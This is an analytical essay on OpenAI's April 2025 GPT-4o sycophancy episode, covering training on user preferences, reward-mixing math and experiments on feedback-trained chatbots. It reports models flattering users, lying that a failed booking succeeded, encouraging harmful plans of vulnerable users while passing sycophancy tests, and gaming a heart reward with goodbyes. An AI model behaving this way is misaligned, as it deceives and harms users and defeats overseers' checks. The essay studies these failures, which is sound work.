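OpenAI does not deny that it tracks how often users return. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that the fact that people return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI had already taken this position in August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success but accepted daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness.

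The reply is only partly reasonable, because people do come back to useful things, but they also came back to HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days. A return rate doesn't show whether users got good advice or just enjoyed the praise. In late 2024, OpenAI ran a month-long study of 981 people with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study does not prove that it hurt them, but it is a reason for the company to look at who is coming back before counting a higher return rate as good news. In October 2025, Turley nevertheless circulated a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

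### Users' choices as training data

In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reposted on Low's blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), people involved in the training described a method OpenAI called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same query and recorded which they preferred. One person who worked on GPT-4o said OpenAI trained a language model to copy users' preferences in these comparisons. After that, the person said, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

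This describes a reward model. OpenAI evidently had a way to turn side-by-side choices into scores, whatever it did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Training on user signals made the model more popular without making it noticeably more capable. Before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning. The company then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and that version did far better than expected. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, according to people who worked on the model, although some staff had warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe.

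The newspaper repeated the claim about side-by-side comparisons in a February 2026 article that To Vima also published as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. The article cited what people involved in training had "previously told the Journal", so it does not independently confirm the claim.

If those people are right, users' approval had been shaping GPT-4o for at least a year when OpenAI added the thumbs reward. In the postmortem, OpenAI only hinted at this, by listing whether users like an answer among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. It did not mention side-by-side comparisons as training data. The Journal did not report how much weight these comparisons had in HH, or whether they were part of the primary reward signal.

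The comparisons also weaken the A/B test as a safeguard. OpenAI judged new versions partly by their "win rate" in the same kind of side-by-side test. A model that has learned from users' choices to win comparisons should do well when other users make the same kind of choice, whether or not its answers are good for them. During the rollback, Fortune quoted a commenter who wrote that more flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side", but that people hate flattery when it is everywhere.

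HH also did well on daily return, which should have been a better check because it gives people time to tire of a model. The test may have been too short, though OpenAI has not published its length. Or most users may never have minded the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not resemble the people in the test. In that case, the average could rise even if the model seriously harmed a few people. If 20 people in a test group of 100,000 became delusional, the group's return rate would barely change, and might even go up. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time, so it had no other measurement that would have identified those 20 people.

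OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful in future models. OpenAI did not deny in either reply that it trained on users' choices. In a memo that December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" and linked this to reaching the top of LM Arena.

### How much weight the employees' words can bear

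The Altman memo is a document by a named person, whereas most of the testimony about the April decision is anonymous. The Times spoke to more than 40 people, but four of them described the daily-return result, three described the Slack channel, and one member of the team described the vibe check. Readers cannot tell whether these sources overlap. The reporters published no test scores and no messages from the channel.

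Some of the 40 people interviewed spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. People who take that risk often have something true to say, but they may also want to look good. Someone from Model Behavior has an interest in having been right about HH, just as Turley has an interest in defending the measures he introduced. The interviews also appeared months after the postmortem, in which OpenAI had already written that the model "felt" slightly off, so a tester who remembers using nearly the same words may be remembering the postmortem.

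The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, licenses its content to the company, as the Journal disclosed. Neither connection seems to have biased the reporting much, since the Journal published the more damaging claim about training.

The employees' account is strongest on three points that OpenAI had already conceded against its own interest: testers had doubts, there was no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to follow the users. The daily-return result is also fairly secure, because four sources support it and OpenAI openly tracks how often users return. The Slack channel probably existed, but its date is uncertain, and whether it conflicts with the postmortem depends on that date.

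### GG, the version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users on 2 May that they were again using an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company called this version GG internally and that it dated from late March. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had returned to a March version, so the November 2024 date in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* is very unlikely to be correct.

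GG was one of the models people had been complaining about. On 18 April, a week before HH was fully in place, a user called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" in a post included in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. On 22 April, Crouse traced the flattery to the March update and described Reddit threads about it with thousands of upvotes.

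Altman had noticed too. On 25 April he agreed with a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately", and on 27 April he made his remark about "the last couple of" updates, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The remark covered both GG and HH. The Times places it after the HH debacle, but Altman made it on the Sunday OpenAI decided to return to GG.

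Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's description of GG as "more balanced" was probably true in comparison with HH. But a user who read the postmortem would have thought the sycophancy had been fixed, when OpenAI had accepted a milder form of it in exchange for better performance elsewhere. The Journal later concluded that the restored model "remained sycophantic".

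The problem may predate GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI released GG on 27 March, so unless the emails all arrived in the last days of that month, some of the senders had been using an earlier version.

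## Why a reward for user approval can produce flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that a reward for users' approval can make a model flatter people even while another reward holds flattery back. Outsiders can examine this claim without OpenAI's data, and the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning supports it. Under the same mathematics, the effect could be slight or overwhelming, depending on numbers that OpenAI did not publish.

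### Two answers and two reward signals

With only a primary signal and a thumbs signal, the weighted sum of rewards becomes:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ is an answer's score on the primary signal and r₂ is its score on the thumbs signal.

Developers don't usually let training raise the total, R, without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that reinforcement learning started with. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Training then aims for the highest possible value of the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

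new probability = starting probability × exp(R/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the new probabilities close to the original model's, while a small β turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability.

OpenAI did not mention such a penalty in its postmortem, and real training only approximates this solution. The formula is still a good guide to which direction a set of rewards pushes a model.

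In an example with invented numbers, a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9, respectively.

With the primary signal alone, R/β is 8 for the candid answer and 5 for the flattering one. The candid answer is therefore exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the flattering one, which gives it a probability of about 95%. The penalty keeps that probability below 100%, because going from 95% to 100% would add 0.014 to the average reward and 0.019 to the penalty. Adding the thumbs signal changes the result as follows.

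| Weights | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Final probability of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary 1, thumbs 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Primary 1, thumbs 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 73% |
| Primary 0.6, thumbs 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 45% |

A thumbs reward can make a model much more flattering without outweighing the primary signal. With the primary signal at 1 and the thumbs reward at 0.4, the candid answer still earns the higher total, but the model now flatters the user 27% of the time instead of 5%.

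### What "weakened the influence" could mean

OpenAI's description of what happened to its primary signal fits both mixtures in the table. In the first, the developer keeps the primary signal's weight the same and adds an opposing signal, while in the second, the developer also cuts the primary signal's weight. The first model flatters in about a quarter of its answers and the second in more than half. With these scores, flattery becomes the more likely answer once the thumbs weight exceeds 0.6 times the primary weight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the April 25 update crossed a threshold like this.

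The influence of each reward depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends normalising each reward separately before combining them, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger. In the example, doubling the gap between the two thumbs scores has the same effect as doubling the thumbs weight. With weights of 1 and 0.4, doubling the gap would cut the candid answer's share from 73% to 27%.

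The formula also shows how several changes could have combined to make the model sycophantic, as OpenAI suggested. Suppose that new training data or saved memories make the flattering answer three times as likely as the candid one before reinforcement learning begins. The primary signal alone would still raise the candid answer's probability to 87%. Adding the thumbs signal at 0.4 to the original, evenly balanced model gives 73%. With both changes, the probability falls to just under 48%, so two changes that each leave the model mostly candid can together make it mostly flattering. Each change also increased flattery on its own, from 5% to 13% with the new data or memories and to 27% with the thumbs signal, so a test for sycophancy could have caught either.

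The same reward weights also have to work for every kind of conversation. The primary signal may separate good answers from bad ones clearly in arithmetic but only slightly when someone asks about a poem or a break-up. If it separated the candid and flattering answers by 0.1 instead of 0.3, a thumbs weight of 0.4 would leave the candid answer at 27%. A balance that works for homework could therefore fail for personal advice. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports a similar problem with helpfulness and harmlessness. Of seven fixed weights, the extreme ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than a weight that changed during training.

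OpenAI may not have used a sum. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Multiplication protects against a fault only when one of the signals scores that fault close to zero. It would not have helped in the business-plan example, where the products are 0.32 for the candid answer and 0.45 for the flattering one, which leaves the candid answer at 21%.

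### What a click leaves out

So far we have assumed that thumbs scores favour flattery. There are reasons to expect this, but they apply more strongly to some kinds of conversation than to others.

Few users rate an AI's responses. Over nine weeks, 372 developers using an AI coding assistant inside Google rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6% (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users did so for about 0.1% of messages. OpenAI has not published a figure for ChatGPT.

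The sample is small, but the bigger problem is that people choose whether to be in it, so it may not resemble the rest. Research on online reviews has found that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave a rating than people with moderate ones, according to *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022). In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people read a flattering answer. It delights 1,000 of them, and 5% of those click thumbs-up. It mildly irritates the other 9,000, and 0.1% of those click thumbs-down. The developer sees 50 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down, an 85% approval rate, even though the answer mildly irritated 90% of its readers.

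Selection could also work against flattery, if flattery enraged a few people and mildly pleased the rest. The effect depends on who feels strongly, which probably varies with the conversation. The Google developers' written replies were negative in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%, so feedback from that kind of work would be mostly complaints. Meta's hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people were bonding with the chatbot, and users often gave them to say goodbye. If a company pools such data, the negative feedback may come mainly from people who found errors at work, and the positive feedback from people who wanted company and found the chatbot charming.

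Treating silence as disapproval is another problem. Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a negative example. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only a little. OpenAI had explicit thumbs-down clicks, which should have been a better signal than silence, but users can also click thumbs-down because they did not like being told the truth.

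Users also click too early to judge an answer by its results. A user who asks whether to invest in a business clicks within seconds, while the consequences may take months. Nam and colleagues noted that people can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand and satisfied by a plausible one that is subtly wrong. They were discussing the tone of users' replies, but they called this a basic problem for any evaluation that relies on feedback. For example, Meta's users tended to send hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, yet the reward model that learned from those hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

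Collecting more clicks wouldn't solve this problem, because clicks don't record what happens to users afterwards. Surveys could partly correct for differences in who clicks, but they wouldn't supply that missing information. There is also no obvious replacement. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These correlations are modest, and continued use doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. Han and colleagues also warned that very long-term signals are much harder to model. OpenAI would face the same difficulty in keeping its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

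### Optimising an imperfect measure too hard

Any reward model is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and training against a proxy can eventually do more harm than good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, two and a half years before the April 25 update. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

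At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. When d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

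Gao and colleagues thought the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A feature such as length can correlate with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. The same could be true of warmth. If friendly answers in ChatGPT's logs were also usually helpful, a reward model could learn to score friendliness highly, and training would then produce answers far more effusive than any that users had rated.

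*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimisation" only for the stage when raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

This may not be what went wrong at OpenAI, however. The 2022 experiment covers the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, not the gap between those judgements and what people want. If users click thumbs-up more often for flattery, even a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would reward it.

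OpenAI's A/B test suggests that this second gap mattered more. Users in the test seemed to like the update, whereas they should have liked it less than the reward model predicted if it had merely exploited that model's errors. The test doesn't rule out overoptimisation, because a model trained beyond the point where it performed best can still score better than its predecessor. But it counts somewhat against Lambert's view that the problem was a reward model that was too easy to exploit.

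### A formal result on sycophancy

In February 2026 a mathematical analysis dealt with sycophancy directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, asked when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They started from the same exponential formula and sorted the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. In terms of the penalty strength β, their result is:

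change in the rate of agreement = s(1 − s)(A − C) / Z

Here s is the starting model's rate of agreement, A is the average of exp(R/β) over its agreeing answers, and C is the same average over its correcting answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when A is greater than C. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, the factor s(1 − s) is close to zero and training changes the model little.

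When training is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. When training is strong, rare answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. The corrections average only 0.3, so weak training (β = 2) increases agreement. Strong training (β = 0.5) reduces it, because the model moves towards the corrections that earn 3. A developer who checked only average scores would wrongly expect strong training to increase agreement too.

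The analysis then traces the reward back to the people who compared answers. If their choices fit the standard statistical model of pairwise preferences, agreement gets a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they win 60 to 40 in nine-tenths of the comparisons and lose 99 to 1 in the rest, they win 54% overall, but the learned reward favours correction.

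This part covers choices between two answers, so it fits single thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks less well than the side-by-side comparisons that the Wall Street Journal described. The earlier part holds for any reward, including one based on thumbs data. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, because people with a misconception will prefer answers that share it. They did not test this, but Schulman had suspected the same.

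They propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient value is β log(A/C), or zero if A ≤ C. They prove that this penalty keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. In practice, it requires a detector that can recognise agreement during training. Users often only imply their beliefs, and the detector would be an imperfect proxy whose errors the model could learn to exploit. They left a practical test of the minimal penalty to future work.

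The correction is also of limited use for the April 25 update because it compares the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, whereas ChatGPT's users compared the update with the previous release. In the business-plan example, with flattery as the behaviour to avoid, the mixture of 1 and 0.4 lowers flattery from 50% at the start to 27%. The condition for amplification does not hold, so the correct penalty is zero. But if a company had trained its previous model on the primary signal alone, that model would have flattered 5% of the time, and the update would raise the rate to 27%. For the mixture of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.02, which only brings flattery back down to 50%. OpenAI could therefore have released a model that flattered much more than its predecessor without meeting the paper's condition.

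The proofs assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. To test whether real reward models score agreement higher, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. But they obtained the agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user, so some of the difference in scores may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The reward models were also trained on comparisons between replies, not on ChatGPT users' clicks.

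### When thumbs data would not cause flattery

Thumbs data should reduce flattery wherever users can quickly see that an answer is wrong. If a chatbot praises broken code, the code still fails, and the programmer has a reason to click thumbs-down. OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong is more convincing for tasks like this than for advice about a relationship or a spiritual awakening, where a bad answer produces no immediate error.

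The reward would also do little damage to a model that almost never flattered users to begin with. If the flattering answer started at 1%, the mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 would raise it only to about 1.2%. Judging by complaints about its March version, GPT-4o was not such a model by April 2025.

A developer could also prevent high user approval from making up for a poor score elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a reward that imposes a heavy penalty whenever a safety score falls below a threshold. In the business plan example, the reward could be the thumbs score minus five times the amount by which the primary score falls below 0.7. The flattering answer would then earn −0.1 and the candid answer 0.4, and the probability of the candid answer would reach 99%. This works only if the primary signal gives flattery a low score. If it mistakenly gave the flattering answer 0.7,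 there would be no penalty, and the probability of the candid answer would fall below 1%.

The simplest safeguard is to give the approval reward a low weight. Han and colleagues gave their heart reward a weight of 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and saw obvious exploitation of the reward only at 0.3. These weights are not directly comparable with those in the business-plan example, because Meta applied each reward to a separate set of prompts. In the business-plan example, a thumbs weight of 0.1 would raise flattery from about 5% to 8%, an increase that testers could easily miss in a few days of hands-on use.

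## Experiments on training with user feedback

The formulas show that rewarding approval can make a model flatter people, but only if people approve more of flattery and the model learns from that difference during training. Researchers have tested both conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the April 25 update, so each experiment reproduces part of it, with a different model and usually a different kind of feedback.

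### What people choose between two answers

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of an answer being picked. However, no single feature changed the probability of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also tended to pick truthful answers.

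They then compared persuasive false answers with true ones. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with a user who believed it, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

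The 95% figure comes from comparing a polished, persuasive answer with a flat contradiction, so the reward model may have favoured the explanation rather than the agreement. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it applies only to misconceptions that are hard to recognise as false. The crowdworkers were judging somebody else's mistake, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may hold the mistaken belief, so clicks are probably a worse guide to the truth than the crowdworkers' judgements.

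Optimizing for Anthropic's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly praised work because the user liked it and repeated users' factual mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training had probably contributed too. Shapira and colleagues later compared public models and found that a version trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

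*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), questions how much of this preference for agreement is a problem, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The study therefore measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that needs correction or qualification. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On two sets of test cases, its judgments matched human judgments about 92% and 93% of the time.

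They applied this grader to three public datasets of human choices between answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
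| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these findings weaken the simple explanation that people's choices teach models to flatter.

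The most relevant figure in the table for ChatGPT is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, the site now called LM Arena, where OpenAI had tested an early GPT-4o. Visitors to the site vote on answers to their own prompts. When they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they clearly tended to choose the answer that told them they were right. OpenAI collected the same kind of choice from ChatGPT users, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Many of ChatGPT's worst answers in April concerned personal matters.

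The figure also fits Schulman and Shapira's suspicion that people are poor judges of answers to their own prompts. It doesn't prove them right, because the three collections also differ in their prompts, their answers and the instructions people received. The Meta researchers also didn't train a model on these choices, so they could not show how much flattery a model would learn from them.

### How people react to a flattering chatbot

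Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, publishing their plans before they collected data. In the first, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and one AI reply to it. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side and another not to.

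In the live experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the hypothetical conflicts, the effects were larger for being in the right (about two points) and for willingness to repair the relationship (about one and a half), while the quality ratings were again 9% higher.

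These experiments are the best evidence that users reward flattery. The sycophantic version was realistic, because it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 such models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The results also match what four OpenAI employees said about HH, which brought users back more often than the other versions in its A/B test.

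A 9% advantage in quality is modest, and its effect on a model would depend on how heavily the developer trained on the feedback. All the participants also filled in a survey, so the advantage could be larger or smaller among the few ChatGPT users who choose to click a feedback button.

People doing technical work may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used two chatbots, which were built to behave alike except that one endorsed any misconception the student expressed and the other corrected it. With the sycophantic chatbot, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other, and their programs performed significantly worse. Yet they rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable,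 and 71% noticed no difference.

This weakens the hope that thumbs-down clicks from programmers would discourage a model from giving bad advice, because the students' programs still ran and only made worse predictions. If users rate good and bad advice equally, a reward based on their approval won't train the model to avoid the bad advice. With only 24 students, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed a small difference in ratings, and experienced programmers might have caught more of the errors.

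### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues warned about training on thumbs feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the April 25 update. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made answers that earned a thumbs-up more likely and the others less likely, and the new version then talked to the simulated users again.

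Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a travel-booking tool failed, the model told the user the booking had gone through. In conversations about politics, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding bad answers, and gave those users background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not explicitly call them gullible.

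Two standard tests for sycophancy often missed the change, even when all users rewarded bad answers. When only 2% did, the scores were the same as before training. A company that adds a general sycophancy test to its release process, as critics wanted OpenAI to do, could therefore miss a model that flatters only vulnerable people. But the flattery in April was widespread enough for users to notice over a weekend, so an ordinary test would probably have caught it.

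Williams and colleagues also tried to counteract the approval reward. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better. In the booking experiment, however, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

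The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of bad answers, and training will probably produce whatever users reward, so the result was partly built into the experiment. The useful findings are how quickly the behavior appeared, how precisely the model picked out the users who would reward it, and how poorly the safeguards worked. OpenAI trained with several other rewards besides user feedback, including the one that it says had held sycophancy in check. The closest equivalent in this experiment was the safety examples, which are a weaker check than a reward that scores every answer.

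### Training on the reactions of real users

The closest public parallel to the April 25 update is an experiment at Meta in which Han and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on users' heart reactions. Like OpenAI, they combined feedback from real users with other rewards and ran a live A/B test of the result, but they also published how much weight they gave each reward, which OpenAI did not.

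The researchers built the reward model from a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation and a label showing whether the last answer had received a heart. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled answers with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score.

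| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, relative to the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test. Hearts per million answers rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the lower weight and to 1,280 with the higher one. The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

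The reward mostly changed the model's personality. Its answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. ChatGPT users complained about similar behavior in April. The result shows that real users' clicks can make a model's answers gushing even when a developer gives them much less weight than helpfulness.

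The model also learned to say goodbye, since messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart in the training data. With the higher weight, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case it answered each of a user's gibberish messages with another goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

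If OpenAI's Model Behavior team was right that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, the model had the opposite fault. A reward based on clicks trains a model to produce the responses people click on, and people may give a thumbs-up to different responses than they give a heart. But HH's eagerness may also have come from something else, such as OpenAI's practice of choosing the version that brought people back most often. Meta's experiment can't show which explanation is right.

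The study's largest gap is that Han and colleagues reported no test of sycophancy. A chatbot can be cheerful without agreeing with falsehoods or endorsing bad plans. In one answer that their reward model scored highly, the chatbot warmly told a user who identified with "the thug life" that he could choose a different path. The answer is effusive but does not endorse what the user was doing.

In Meta's A/B test, users gave the most hearts to the version with the lowest helpfulness score. A model can therefore do well with users while getting worse by the developer's other measures, which raises a concern about OpenAI's decision to release HH. Meta's offline tests showed the decline, whereas OpenAI wrote that its own generally looked good. This could mean that OpenAI gave the thumbs reward less weight, or that its tests did not cover the kinds of conversation in which the model had become worse.

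Han and colleagues also found some support for Lambert's guess that OpenAI had trained a reward model on individual clicks. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the full pairs. This shows that the method is practical, although the labels came from direct comparisons and so were cleaner than real clicks.

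### Flattery from a reward that does not use clicks

Developers can also reward flattery without using feedback from users. Many now have a language model score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong about a fact.

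For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the second group and 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral rubric. The gap between the two groups grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and by the end the copy trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at six points.

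These are small effects in a very small model, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce them. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in both directions. The result still matters for OpenAI's explanation because the company never identified its primary reward signal. If that signal included a model's judgement of whether answers were supportive or empathetic, it could have encouraged some of the flattery that OpenAI credited it with restraining.

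### Memory and personal context

OpenAI named memory as another possible cause but had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy. Later experiments have found that memory increased sycophancy in most of the models tested, although the size of the increase varied greatly.

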